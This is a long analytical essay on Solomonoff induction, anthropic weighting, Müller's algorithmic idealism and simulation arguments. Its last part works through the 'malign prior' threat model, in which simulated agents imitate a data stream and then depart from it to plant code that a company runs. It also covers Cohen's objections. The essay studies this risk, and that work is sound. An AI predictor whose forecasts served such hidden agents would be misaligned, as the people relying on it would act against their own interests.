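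The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the dependence on size an advantage. In one thought experiment, a conscious mind runs on a computer whose circuits are two atoms thick. Someone slowly peels the two layers apart until there are two computers, each one atom thick. If every computer counted equally, the number of minds would double at some instant during the peeling, and it is hard to say which instant. Under UDASSA, there are two pointers from the start, one to each layer, so the total weight never changes.

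UDASSA also has less trouble with infinite populations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assessed UDASSA in 2021, considered a coin toss that creates a million identical people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. If you favour worlds in proportion to how many people share your experience, you become certain of tails, and then can't divide your confidence evenly among infinitely many rooms. Carlsmith's version of UDASSA locates people by their room numbers in binary and divides a person's weight by three for each extra digit. The rooms after the millionth together get only about 0.03% of the total weight, so heads and tails stay almost equally likely.

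The same rule makes you 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10, which Carlsmith found hard to believe. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. The rule gives room 1 a probability of 75%. Under the rule, you should accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, because it is worth $5 on average. But you accept it both times you wake, so you always lose $40 in total. Carlsmith objected that the person in room 2 is no less real, so it is strange to adopt a rule that guarantees they will be wrong.

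Carlsmith's other main criticism is that nobody knows which locating programs are the shortest. Suppose heads creates one person in room 0, and tails creates two people, in rooms 0 and 1. If the program locates people by room number, all three have equal weight and the probability of heads is 1/3. If it picks a random person from the world, the two people under tails share the weight that one person has under heads, and the probability is 1/2. Thick circuits likewise get extra weight if the program points at atoms or regions of space, but not if it lists computers. Carlsmith concluded that we are close to clueless about what the theory implies. This seems the more damaging criticism, because a supporter could accept unequal odds between copies but can't use the theory without knowing what the odds are.

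Dai has since rejected UDASSA. One of Dai's objections is that it implies a simulated person should pay a great deal to move to a computer with thicker wires, even though they could not notice any difference. Dai also explored treating such weights as a measure of how much one cares about different observers, which makes them preferences rather than beliefs. In Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a policy by its consequences for all its copies together, so it needs no probability of being any one of them. In Carlsmith's example, such an agent would turn down the bet if it cared about both wakings equally.

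### Müller's observers without a world

UDASSA still finds most observers by generating a world and searching it. The physicist Markus Müller has worked since 2017 on a theory that assumes no world at all. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, begins with an *observer state*, a finite string of bits x that contains everything in an observer's memory and current observations, whether conscious or not. The central postulate is that an observer in state x moves next to x0 or x1, and that the Solomonoff prior, rescaled to remove its missing probability, gives the chances:

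$$P(x \to xa) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}, \qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

For Solomonoff, these numbers are the degrees of belief a predictor should have. For Müller, they are the actual chances of what happens to the observer, like the chance in quantum theory that a detector will click. They apply even to an insect that crawls towards the edge of a table and can't calculate anything. Since the numbers depend on the reference machine, Müller counts a result as a prediction only if it is the same for every universal machine.

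To derive a world from the mathematics, Müller relies on the result already mentioned, that an observer has a chance of at least 2^(−K(μ)) of ending up with experiences that follow a given computable distribution μ. Solomonoff's convergence theorem shows that μ gives probability 1 to a set S of infinite streams on which the prior's forecasts approach μ's. The prior also gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so it must give S a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)).

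If an observer's experiences come to follow a simple distribution μ, a short program generates μ. While the program runs, the computer's memory holds much more than the observer's own bits, and the observer can predict the next bits by working out what is happening in that memory. Müller says this process is what we call the external world. It starts in a simple state and grows more complicated, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. In this view, a brick is only part of a useful model, but the model correctly predicts that dropping the brick on your foot will hurt. The derivation has a gap, because Müller doesn't know whether an observer's chances converge with probability 1 to some computable distribution.

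Whether other people share your world needs a separate argument. Suppose your world contains a friend, Bob, whose brain holds the string x. The laws of your world give probabilities for how that string will change, and the postulate gives probabilities for what will happen to an observer in state x. If x contains enough data about your world, the two sets of probabilities nearly agree, and you and Bob share that world. If x is much simpler than the laws of your world together with Bob's place in it, the probabilities can differ widely. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) calls Bob a "probabilistic changeling" when they do. You would go on seeing somebody who behaves like Bob, while the observer who had been in state x would probably experience something else.

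The number of copies doesn't directly affect these chances. Müller considers a universe with one Bob on a planet and 10^90 *Boltzmann brains*, which are random clumps of matter that happen to contain Bob's exact state and will soon experience chaos. Counting copies would make chaos 10^90 times as likely as an ordinary next moment. Under the postulate, an observer in state x isn't located in any of the copies, so only the continuations of x matter. A program that searches the universe at random for brains is short, but it is very unlikely to produce x. A program that searches for x must contain x, so it is very long. Both therefore have far less weight than the program that follows Bob on the planet.

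### What happens to someone who is scanned

Müller's main example is a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain, destroying it in the process, and to run the result in a simulated world. The patient asks whether they will really wake up there. The doctor replies that there is a human now and a computer program later, and that there is nothing else to know. Müller thinks the question has an answer, but that nobody else can check it, because the simulated person will say "yes, I woke up" whether the patient survived or a new person began with the patient's memories.

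In the slides *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2026) calls such cases "private experiments". Physicists usually predict an observation by modelling the world, finding the observer in it and reading off what happens at that place. This method fails when the observer is copied, because the model then contains two such places. In one thought experiment, somebody duplicates a woman called Freya inside a closed laboratory. A colleague outside asks which side of the room she is on, and whichever copy answers more slowly is destroyed. The colleague sees one Freya go in and one come out, and may think there was a single fact about her position to discover. Statistics from repeated experiments would show which copy tends to answer faster, not what Freya should have expected.

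Müller's postulate implies that the patient has some chance of waking up in the simulation, and that this chance depends only on the patient's state. Müller says that finding the chance amounts to estimating how complex the possible next states are, but gives no estimate for the patient.

The claims about people who already live in a simulation are more definite. A *closed* simulation receives nothing from outside except its program and perhaps random bits. Once a simulated person's state is rich enough, the simulated world is the best explanation of that state, whether or not a computer runs it. Switching the computer off therefore leaves the chances of what the person will experience next essentially unchanged. Müller concludes that running a closed simulation in which someone suffers does no harm, just as showing a war documentary doesn't hurt the soldiers in it. In an *open* simulation,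 the programmers intervene or talk to the inhabitants. Over time, the programmers' world becomes part of the best explanation of what the inhabitants observe, and the programmers' choices can then cause real suffering.

A single sudden intervention works differently. Suppose the programmers put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of a simulated woman called Charlie. Nothing in her state up to that moment suggests a rabbit, so under Müller's theory the observer in that state will probably continue in a world without one, and not as the figure on the screen who stares at the rabbit.

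Relying on these conclusions would be reckless. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) points out that the claim about switching off simulations depends on the theory and doesn't follow from computer science or physics alone. Müller hopes that success in ordinary physics would justify trust in the stranger cases. But the theory agrees with ordinary physics because Solomonoff's theorem guarantees good predictions for any computable process, and it would agree just as well if a real world produced the data. Deriving features of quantum physics from the postulates would be better evidence. The 2019 paper argues that a few can be derived, but Müller still counts this derivation among the main open problems.

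Müller also admits that the present version can't describe forgetting, since an observer state only gains bits. If a meteorite hits Bob, his friends see him die, but the postulate requires the observer in Bob's state to move on to a longer state that includes every earlier memory. Müller thinks this is probably a flaw in the mathematics and is working on a version that allows memory loss. Until that version exists, the theory is of little use for describing death, or a scan that loses part of the patient's memory.

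Müller replies to the charge of solipsism that the theory treats every possible observer state the same way, so it doesn't single out one mind as the only real one. That answers the charge that only one mind exists, but if your friend were a changeling, their experiences would still not match what you see.

Müller's theory accepts only results that hold on every machine, which is a particular problem for copying. A suitable choice of machine can give the next bit almost any probability, so the results that remain are mainly about what happens after a great deal of data. The first frame after a single copying is not such a case. Some machines would give camera A the shorter pointer and others camera B, so the theory gives neither 8 to 1 nor even odds for the red room.

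## A simulated copy of the camera's feed

Duplicating a robot gives the world a second camera, but a webcam's feed can also be duplicated without one. A computer could calculate what the webcam would record and write the same bits to a file. Solomonoff induction has to consider such simulated streams because its hypotheses cover every computable process, including worlds that contain computers.

Real worlds are less certain than simulated ones to be among the hypotheses. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) connects computer science with physics through the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any physical process. If the thesis is true, there is a program for the real street outside the window. If it is false, the prior may contain exact programs for simulated streets but only approximations to the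 real one. Sterkenburg considers the thesis hard to evaluate. The forecasts are fairly safe either way, because the method does nearly as well as any computable predictor even when nature isn't computable, but this guarantee doesn't extend to conclusions about the source of the observations.

### Four programs that predict a typist

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes four kinds of program that could predict what a person will type next.

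| What the program simulates | What makes it long | What keeps it short |
|---|---|---|
| The person and the room | The exact state of a brain and its surroundings | The keyboard is easy to find |
| The Earth | The exact state of a planet | There is only one planet to search |
| The universe from its beginning | Finding one keyboard in all of space and time | The starting conditions are simple |
| Another universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours | Finding the keyboard inside their simulation | Their universe may be simpler than ours |

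Xu expects a program that simulates the whole universe to be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth or the room, because the universe began in a simpler state than either of them is in now. Running time also doesn't affect a program's weight in the Solomonoff prior. A program that loops 2^1000 times can be shorter than one that loops 982,093 times, if the larger number is easier to write down. Simulating the billions of years before the first keystroke therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length. But the program probably needs a very complicated procedure to pick out the typing, so its total length could still be large.

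Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to explain how the shortest program that describes our universe could work by simulating another one. The python^10 interpreter deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless it appears ten times in a row, reduces each run of ten to a single copy, and runs what is left as ordinary Python. A program with 500 letters and digits therefore takes 5,000 when written this way. But Python has a command, exec, that runs text inside quotation marks as code. A programmer can write exec in 40 characters and put the ordinary program in quotation marks, for a total of little more than 540. For nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program is an ordinary Python program passed to exec.

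Our universe might be awkward to write on the reference machine in the same way. If a much simpler universe produces inhabitants who simulate ours on computers, a program can run that universe and read the keystrokes from their simulation. Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one short rule.

The detour saves bits only if our universe is easy to find among the things those inhabitants simulate. Suppose our laws take 16,000 bits and theirs take 500. If they run every possible universe program, the pointer needs about 16,000 bits to specify which program is ours. The detour then takes more bits than the direct route, just as specifying a multiverse that contains every computable universe saves no bits over specifying ours alone. For the detour to be shorter, they must simulate universes like ours far more often than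 a random choice of programs would.

### Odds that data cannot change

Suppose the shortest program for a real webcam's feed has 1,000 bits and the shortest program for a simulated one has 1,010. Realistic programs would be much longer, but only the difference matters. Let x be any file that both programs print. Each gives x a probability of 1, so

$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid x)}{P(\text{simulation}\mid x)}=\frac{2^{-1000}\times 1}{2^{-1010}\times 1}=2^{10}=1{,}024$$

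The file cancels out of the odds, so they stay at 1,024 to 1 from the first frame through a thousand years of footage. If no other programs existed, the simulation would keep a probability of about 0.1% forever.

This uncertainty doesn't harm the forecasts, because the two programs predict the same future frames. The guarantee on total loss doesn't distinguish between them either, because a predictor that stays within 1,000 bits of the camera program's loss is automatically within 1,010 bits of the simulation's.

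Good prediction therefore doesn't identify the source. If an engineer inspected a very successful predictor and found that it gave the camera program more weight than the simulation program, they would learn only which program is shorter on that reference machine. On a machine that favoured simulations by 20 bits more, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simulation, and both programs would still make the same forecasts. There may not even be a hidden fact for the odds to describe, if Müller is right that observer states come before any external world.

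Data can still provide strong evidence against imperfect simulations. Suppose the program for a simulated street is 50 bits shorter than the camera program because it uses cruder physics for rain. It starts with odds of 2^50 to 1 in its favour. If it gives each rainy frame half the probability that the camera program does, it loses one bit of this advantage per frame. The two programs are equally probable after 50 rainy frames, and after 100 the odds are 2^50 to 1 in favour of the camera program.

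Footage could also provide evidence of a simulation. If the noise in the pixels repeated exactly after every billion values, as the output of a simple random number generator might, programs containing such a generator would gain far more weight than programs without one. The repetition would show that a generator produced the noise, but not whether it ran on a simulator's computer or in a faulty chip in a real webcam, unless the two left different traces in the file.

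### One planet and a trillion reconstructions

A simulation's program being 10 bits longer was only an assumption. Wei Dai has argued that the real difference might be close to zero, in a comment that Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The comment compares two universes. Predictoria contains a planet whose inhabitants want to use the Solomonoff prior for prediction. Adversaria contains a civilisation that has spread through its whole universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Both universes have the same laws P and no randomness, but they may start in different conditions, I_P and I_A. The two description lengths are

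$$L_{\text{real}}=K(P)+K(I_P\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the planet}\mid\ldots)$$

$$L_{\text{sim}}=K(P)+K(I_A\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to one simulation}\mid\ldots)$$

where K(a | b) is the number of bits needed to describe a once b is known, and the dots stand for everything earlier in the same line.

The laws cancel out, and the starting conditions might be about equally simple. Adversaria's computers and engineers add no bits, because they develop from its starting conditions without further instructions. That leaves only the pointers to compare. Dai supposes that each simulation is a full-scale physical reconstruction of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can alter events. A camera inside one has a real lens and sensor, so the same bridge rule works for it. A digital simulation would be harder to read, because the observer program would have to decode a computer's memory. *Does SI Disfavor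 Computationalism?* makes the same point about minds, where each layer of interpretation adds bits.

Dai concludes that each reconstruction has roughly the weight of the real planet, so a trillion of them together far outweigh it. The argument also requires civilisations like Adversaria to be a fairly common outcome for civilisations like Predictoria.

The step from one reconstruction to a trillion depends on how a program finds them. Suppose it uses a numbered list. Describing what belongs on the list takes D bits, and choosing one of N entries takes log₂ N more. All the copies together then have the weight

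$$N\times 2^{-(D+\log_2 N)}=2^{-D}$$

and N has disappeared. A trillion copies weigh no more than one, because each copy's pointer is 40 bits longer and a trillion is about 2^40.

If a program instead uses coordinates, specifying each place takes c bits, however many copies exist elsewhere, so the total weight is N × 2^(−c), which grows with N. The Solomonoff prior adds the weights of both kinds of program, so the larger total dominates. The table is based on three assumptions: coordinates take 120 bits in either universe, D is the same for the original and for the list of copies, and the programs are otherwise equal.

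| Bits to describe the planet or the list (D) | Weight of the original | Weight of a trillion copies | Odds for the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2^(−60) | 2^(−60) | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 2^(−100) | 2^(−80) | about a million to 1 |
| 130 | 2^(−120) | 2^(−80) | about a trillion to 1 |

The number of copies matters when they are hard to describe as a group. This favours Dai more than the cancellation of N suggests at first. Specifying a camera's position and starting time by coordinates takes about 370 bits, and defining "simulated planet" in terms of particles and fields could easily take more.

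Adding more copies doesn't increase their combined weight without limit, though. All the pointers into one universe form a prefix-free set, so their weights add up to at most 1, and the copies together can never outweigh the program for the universe that contains them. Their combined weight depends on the fraction of Adversaria's addresses they occupy. Only copies that reproduce the webcam's file count, so if the trillion simulations show a trillion different planets and only one matches the file, the rest add no weight.

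Wyeth at first rejected the argument because Adversaria's pointer also has to specify the planet, but later decided that the two pointers have different alternatives to rule out. In Predictoria, data might be read from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so the pointer needs bits to specify a sensor on an inhabited planet. The simulators in Adversaria care only about planets with decision makers, so their choice of what to simulate already rules out most of these alternatives. The comparison then depends on whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to specify than the pointer to Predictoria's predictor. Wyeth finds the answer unclear but thinks that any advantage for Adversaria should be small, because the pointer can't take many more bits than the physics. Adversaria's physics produces a universe full of intelligent life, so describing intelligence should take few extra bits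 once that physics is known, and a description of intelligence makes Predictoria's predictor easy to point to.

Wyeth credits Abram Demski with the observation that simulations might appear so late in Adversaria that pointing to them takes many bits, which could turn the comparison against Adversaria. Specifying one year out of 10^10 takes 33 bits, while specifying one out of 10^100 takes 332. The additional 299 bits would far outweigh the 40 that a trillion copies can gain.

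### When the imitation stops

Simulations that match the camera for ever never affect a forecast. The ones that matter for prediction contain a departure, a moment at which the simulated stream stops matching the one it imitates. If an observer program has to say that the departure happens at step t, it needs enough bits to specify t. Weights of 1/t would add up to infinity, so they can't serve as probabilities. A common choice that falls only slightly faster is 1/(t (ln t)²). Adding these weights over all steps after T gives approximately

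$$\int_T^\infty \frac{dt}{t(\ln t)^2}=\frac{1}{\ln T}$$

If the count starts at step 3, the weights add up to about 1.07, so 1/ln T is close to the fraction still left after T steps.

| Steps without a departure | Time at one frame per second | Bits to specify a typical departure then | Weight left for later departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 12 days | 27 | 0.072 |
| 10^12 | 32,000 years | 49 | 0.036 |

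The weight falls very slowly, halving only when the number of steps is squared. If simulations with departures start out with about as much weight as the programs that never depart, then after a million frames without a departure, the predictor still assigns a probability of nearly 7% to one occurring eventually. The probability of a departure in the next frame is only about 5 in a billion, so nearly all of the 7% comes from departures in the distant future.

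Dai expected a predictor in Predictoria to anticipate departures constantly, because simulations would outweigh the real planet at every moment. There is a limit to how long this can go on. Let the simulations that eventually depart start with R times the weight of the programs that never do. Each uneventful step removes the simulations that would have departed then. However the departures are spread over time, the predictor gave a probability of at least 1/(1 + R) to the stream's never departing. By the same logarithm argument that gives the total error bound, the probabilities it gives to a departure at each step can add up to at most

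$$\ln(1+R)$$

If R is a trillion, that is 27.6. The predictor could assign a probability above one half to an immediate departure at most 55 times. Over its lifetime, it would lose at most 40 bits by giving weight to the trillion simulations, which is less than the data in two uncompressed pixels of webcam footage.

Dai suggests that the simulators could maintain their weight by stopping each simulation some time after its departure and using the computer to run a new one from the real planet's unaltered history. But a program that reads one of these later simulations was in the prior from the beginning, and its weight was already part of R. Restarting can make R larger and spread the departures over a longer time, but it can't keep the combined weight constant forever, because the weights of all programs in the prior sum to at most 1.

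Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting simple moments. Wyeth treats all the simulations with different departure times as one hypothesis, with fixed physics and an unknown moment of intervention. The simulators are likely to intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 moments can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits, and a similar limit applies at any other length, so simple moments eventually become rare. As they pass without an intervention, Predictoria should learn that it isn't in a simulation that departs.

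Wyeth also points out that this gives little comfort in the short run. Description lengths grow so slowly that the worry could last for many years, especially around important moments. If "2 to the power of 20" takes 12 bits to write and a typical number of that size takes 27, a departure at step 1,048,576 is about 33,000 times as likely as one at an ordinary step nearby. Times that aren't round numbers can also have short descriptions, such as "the first frame that shows snow" if the program already contains the concept of snow.

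Hutter defends the extra caution at such moments by citing 1 January 2000, a simple date on which people expected major software problems. Nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates, and because the probabilities have a finite total, they can't be high too often. Hutter adds that we often don't know when a sequence began. Nobody knows exactly how many times the sun has risen, and averaging over the possible counts smooths out the peaks. This helps less with a webcam because its file has a definite first frame.

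A more direct objection to departures is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that continues. Xu replies that the switch need not be an instruction in the program. If the inhabitants of the simulating universe decide when to stop imitating the camera, their decision follows from the history of that universe and adds no bits to the program. This answers the objection about length, but the limit of ln(1 + R) still applies, because it depends only on the weights of the programs and not on what causes the departures.

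### Brains in vats and simulated ancestors

Philosophers debated observations that could have more than one source long before anyone measured program lengths. In the brain-in-a-vat scenario, a computer feeds a brain all the signals that a body in an ordinary world would send it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, the sceptic argues that your experience would be exactly as it is now if you were such a brain. The sceptic concludes that you don't know that you aren't one, and therefore don't know anything about the external world that would be false if you were.

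Some replies accept that the experiences would be identical but argue that the ordinary explanation is still more probable. Michael Huemer takes this approach in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (2016) and credits Laurence BonJour with an early defence of it. A computer could feed a brain almost anything, including static, so the bare vat hypothesis gives a low probability to the stable, orderly experiences people have, much lower than the ordinary hypothesis does.

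The economist Bryan Caplan asked why we shouldn't compare the real-world theory with a more specific rival, a simulation of the real world. Huemer answered that one can add an assumption A to the vat hypothesis B so that together they entail the evidence. But the combination has the prior probability

$$P(B\text{ and }A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)$$

so whatever it gains by fitting the evidence, it pays for in the prior. If the computer could equally well produce 2^50 kinds of experience, the assumption that it produces ours has a probability of 2^(−50).

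In a program, A is the part that specifies what to simulate. A program that describes our whole universe and then adds a vat is longer than the program for our universe alone. If the vat takes 100 extra bits, the odds against it are 2^100 to 1. This argument is convincing when somebody has simply stipulated the vat's contents. It is weaker against Xu's simple universe or Dai's Adversaria, where the simulators' own history determines what they simulate. In those hypotheses the pointer specifies A, and nobody has shown that the pointer must be as long as the description of our laws.

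The same preference for simplicity also leaves some probability on sceptical scenarios. In *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios*, Gabriel Wu imagines a fetus that has not yet received any information about the universe, and uses a simplicity prior to work out what it should expect. Such a prior gives every scenario with a finite description a positive probability. If a sceptical scenario's program is d bits longer than the ordinary one and prints the same experiences, the odds against it relative to the ordinary program stay at 2^d to 1, however much experience accumulates.

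Nobody knows how large d is. In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel assigns about 1% credence to all radically sceptical scenarios combined, including being a brain in a vat, dreaming, and having come into existence a few moments ago. For a Solomonoff predictor, those odds of 99 to 1 against the sceptical scenarios correspond to an advantage of 6.6 bits. Hutter's two guesses for the length of a program for known physics differ by about 144,000 bits. Most of that uncertainty cancels if the sceptical scenario has the same physics, but if it takes place in a different universe, present estimates can't support 1% over 50% or one in a trillion.

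Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, avoids the added complexity of a second universe. Bostrom considered advanced civilisations that could run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. If such civilisations run enough of these simulations, most people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom held that, without other evidence, our confidence that we are simulated should equal the fraction of such people who are. He concluded that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

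The simulators can live in our own universe at a later date, so both hypotheses can use the same universe program. Huemer's reply about extra assumptions is then much weaker, and the comparison depends on the lengths of the pointers. Suppose there is one original person and 999 simulated copies. Bostrom's rule gives a 99.9% chance of being simulated. A Solomonoff predictor gives the same figure if coordinates of equal length locate all thousand. If equally short descriptions pick out the original and the group of copies, it gives 50%, and adding another million copies doesn't change that.

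The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised a version of the argument in 2026 on different grounds. The argument's main premise is that simulated beings will probably exist in the future, and it concludes that I am probably one of them, although I know that I'm not in the future. If evidence about physics and technology makes simulated people likely later but unlikely now, then knowing the date seems to rule out being one.

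A defender of the argument can reply that a simulated ancestor would see the same date on the calendar. Whether this reply works depends on whether a person's evidence includes the date itself or only its appearance. That question doesn't arise for a Solomonoff predictor, because its evidence is the file, and a webcam simulated in the year 3000 can stamp every frame with 2026.

A predictor and the people who use it might therefore disagree about whether they live in a simulation. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* warns that an AI and its users could assign radically different probabilities to a particular kind of simulation. If they disagree because their priors differ, and the rival hypotheses predict the same observations, sharing all their data would not resolve the disagreement.

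## Simulators who want to change the prediction

The limit on how much a predictor can lose to departures applies to its whole lifetime, so a single forecast could account for much of the loss. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside some of the prior's hypotheses would try to choose which one. They would imitate a real data stream until somebody was about to base an important decision on the prediction, then write whatever would lead to the decision they wanted. Christiano called the Solomonoff prior "malign" for this reason. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the debate, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025.

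### How agents could get into a forecast

Suppose a company uses an ideal Solomonoff predictor to forecast what a trusted engineer will type next, and runs the forecast text as a program. The predictor's file already contains years of the engineer's typing.

Christiano's argument starts with short programs that generate large worlds with simple laws. Christiano expected that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could produce worlds rich enough for life. Evolution would produce agents with preferences, whom Christiano calls consequentialists, and they would eventually spread through much of their world. Like the engineers in Dai's Adversaria, they add nothing to the length of the universe program.

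Some of these agents work out their own physics completely and notice that a short program generates their world. They realise that anyone elsewhere who uses the Solomonoff prior gives weight to such programs. Nothing can travel between the two worlds, but if an observer program reads some part of the agents' world, the agents can change that part and so change the data that contributes to the other person's forecast. An *output channel* is a place in the world together with a way of reading it.

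Xu gives an example from our own universe of an observer program that, every hour from the year 2100 onwards, writes 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could make this program write any message they liked by moving iron on and off the Moon. The rule is too complicated to have much weight, so agents would look for channels with shorter descriptions. In the Game of Life, these might be cells that were alive at the start.

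The agents then search for worlds where people use the prior to make important decisions. They simulate those worlds, find the data that the predictors receive and write the same data into their channels. In the example, they copy every keystroke of the engineer, so the programs that read these channels survive every update. When the company asks for the program it will run, the agents write one that serves their goals. Xu suggests that it might even recreate the agents in the company's world. If the programs that read their channels have 80% of the weight by then, the agents' text has an 80% probability in the forecast. The engineer's next real keystrokes would rule those programs out, but the company may already have run the agents' code.

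### Two advantages over the true camera

Accurate data alone would not give the agents much influence, because the program for the real source prints accurate data too. Christiano argued that the agents might outweigh that program because their output channel takes fewer bits to specify and because of what he called the anthropic update.

A program for a real camera needs a pointer and a bridge rule, and the bridge rule may be longer than the laws of physics. In a later discussion, Christiano imagined that our physics was the Game of Life. A file on Earth would then be a pattern of magnetisation on a disk moving through space, with every atom made of cells. An observer program would need a great many instructions to find the file and turn it into bits. Agents who understood the laws could store their bits in a form that a much shorter program can read. They would also simulate the Earth,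 find the camera and decode its file format inside their own world, so these steps would add nothing to the program's length.

The agents still have to pick the right stream to imitate from all the streams in all the worlds they could simulate. The anthropic update narrows the choice because the agents want to influence decisions, so they can ignore every stream that nobody uses to make one.

Let c be the share of the prior's weight that belongs to programs whose output the agents control and use for this purpose. Call a stream important if somebody gives it to the Solomonoff prior before a major decision, and let i be the share of the weight that belongs to ordinary programs for important streams. If the ordinary program for our camera has weight w, and the agents choose among important streams in proportion to their ordinary weights, they imitate our camera with probability w/i. This gives

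$$\frac{\text{weight of the agents' programs}}{\text{weight of the camera program}}=\frac{c\times w/i}{w}=\frac{c}{i}$$

The length of the camera program cancels out. If c is one in a million and i is one in a billion, the agents outweigh the camera by 1,000 to 1. If the two figures are swapped, the camera outweighs the agents by the same factor. Christiano found it plausible that c is more than one in a million or one in a billion, once we set aside programs that do nothing interesting. Supporters of the argument expect i to be even smaller, because hardly any of the data in the possible worlds affects anything important.

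The agents can narrow their aim further by ignoring predictors whose reference machines make the agents' world complicated, since the length of the agents' own program depends on the reference machine. Xu mentions that predictors might counter this by letting precise details of history determine their reference machine, so that agents would need a lot of resources to work out which one a predictor uses.

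### How much the estimates can support

Xu tried to put numbers on the argument, using the Game of Life as the agents' universe.

| Quantity | Xu's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 bytes | Programmers' contests to write it as briefly as possible |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | A guess that an 8-by-8 grid is large enough |
| Rule for reading one cell at intervals | 2 bytes | A guess |
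| Complete universe of agents | About 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 | The rows above, with a margin |
| Information that an important decision depends on this prior | At least a million bytes | A guess |
| Universes whose reference machine suits the agents | One in a million to one in a billion | A guess |
| Decisions that are important | One in a thousand | A guess that Xu considers conservative |

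Only the first row is based on programs that people have written. Known versions of the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language, and a friend of Xu's judged that the 6-byte version contains about 4 bytes of information. Xu uses the smallest figure because the agents can target reference machines that favour them. Nobody has found a pattern that leads to intelligent life. The closest evidence is that some 10-cell patterns grow for ever and a 12-cell pattern copies itself in a variant of the game.

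The estimates don't settle whether c is larger than i. A universe of 16 bytes takes 128 bits, so c would be about 2^(−128). Multiplying the last two rows gives between one in a billion and one in a trillion, which saves the agents 30 to 40 bits. They would still trail the camera by about 90 bits. The rest of the saving would have to come from everything else that makes an important stream unusual: most programs don't generate worlds, most worlds may have no observers, and most observers never use the prior.

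Xu's million bytes would cover that gap many times over, but the figure is doubtful as a description length because a large amount of data can have a short description. Xu also admits that the figure is somewhat circular. Hutter's naive program for physics, plus a bridge rule of the same length, would describe a webcam's entire footage in only about 40,000 bytes. The phrase "data that somebody gives to the Solomonoff prior before an important decision" is shorter still, and a program that implements it might also be short.

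### Cohen's objection that nobody inside can see the output

In 2021 the researcher Michael Cohen argued that agents could not know which part of their world a program reads. In the standard construction, a machine calculates on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which it can't read back. The agents are patterns on the work tapes, and nothing there depends on what the machine has written as output, so they could not learn anything about the output by experiment.

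Cohen gave the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. The machine's next action depends on its state and the three symbols it is reading, which makes 10 × 2³ = 80 possible situations. In each one it might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 10^38. All of them are compatible with everything the agents can observe. For every rule that writes a 1 in some situation, another rule of the same length writes a 0. The agents therefore face about 127 bits of uncertainty that intelligence can't reduce.

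Cohen also doubted that agents could easily change the prediction by acting on some special corner of their world. If a program that prints our data got it from a very simple region, a much simpler program could probably print the same data. Agents who believe their world affects somebody's forecast should therefore expect the program to read something complex, perhaps the history of their whole society, which few of their neighbours would let them rearrange.

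Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know which rule applies. None of the 3^80 basic rules prints a camera's file either. A program that prints one needs extra instructions to find and decode it, and the camera's builders knew nothing about those instructions. The agents can look for channels that need fewer extra instructions. They might control the highest-energy collisions in their universe, arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, or build a quadrillion cameras. They can use many channels at once and ignore those they can't affect, though they would never learn whether any of it worked.

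Suppose, with invented figures, that reading the camera takes 400 extra bits and that the agents control 1,000 channels that take 300 bits each. Together, the channels have about 2^110 times the camera's weight, before the agents divide it among the streams they imitate. This is why the agents could still influence the prediction without knowing which channel is the right one. Christiano granted that the camera has two advantages, but judged both to be small. It exists earlier in history, and its world has fewer other remarkable things to point at. The first advantage may be larger if Demski is right that very late times take many bits to specify.

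### A program that aims without agents

Cohen's other objection, which seems stronger to me, is that a program could make the anthropic update directly. It would search all possible worlds for data that somebody gives to the prior before an important decision, and print one such stream, chosen in proportion to its ordinary weight. This program would have the agents' full advantage in choosing which data to output, but would never depart from the stream to change the prediction.

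In the formula, i can't be smaller than the direct program's weight, because that weight goes to important streams. The agents can outweigh the camera only if they take fewer bits to specify than the direct program. Cohen estimated both bit counts and gave ranges for where the estimates might move after another hour of thought.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
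|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program has printed nothing before they act | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They control a channel and guess correctly how it works | 40, later 25 | 18 to 150, later 15 to 60 |
| They decide to imitate important streams | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to depart | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| **All of the above** | **96, later 81** | |
| Direct program without agents | 30 | 18 to 100 |

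With the later figures, the direct program is 51 bits shorter, which gives it about two quadrillion times the weight. The ranges are wide enough to reverse the result.

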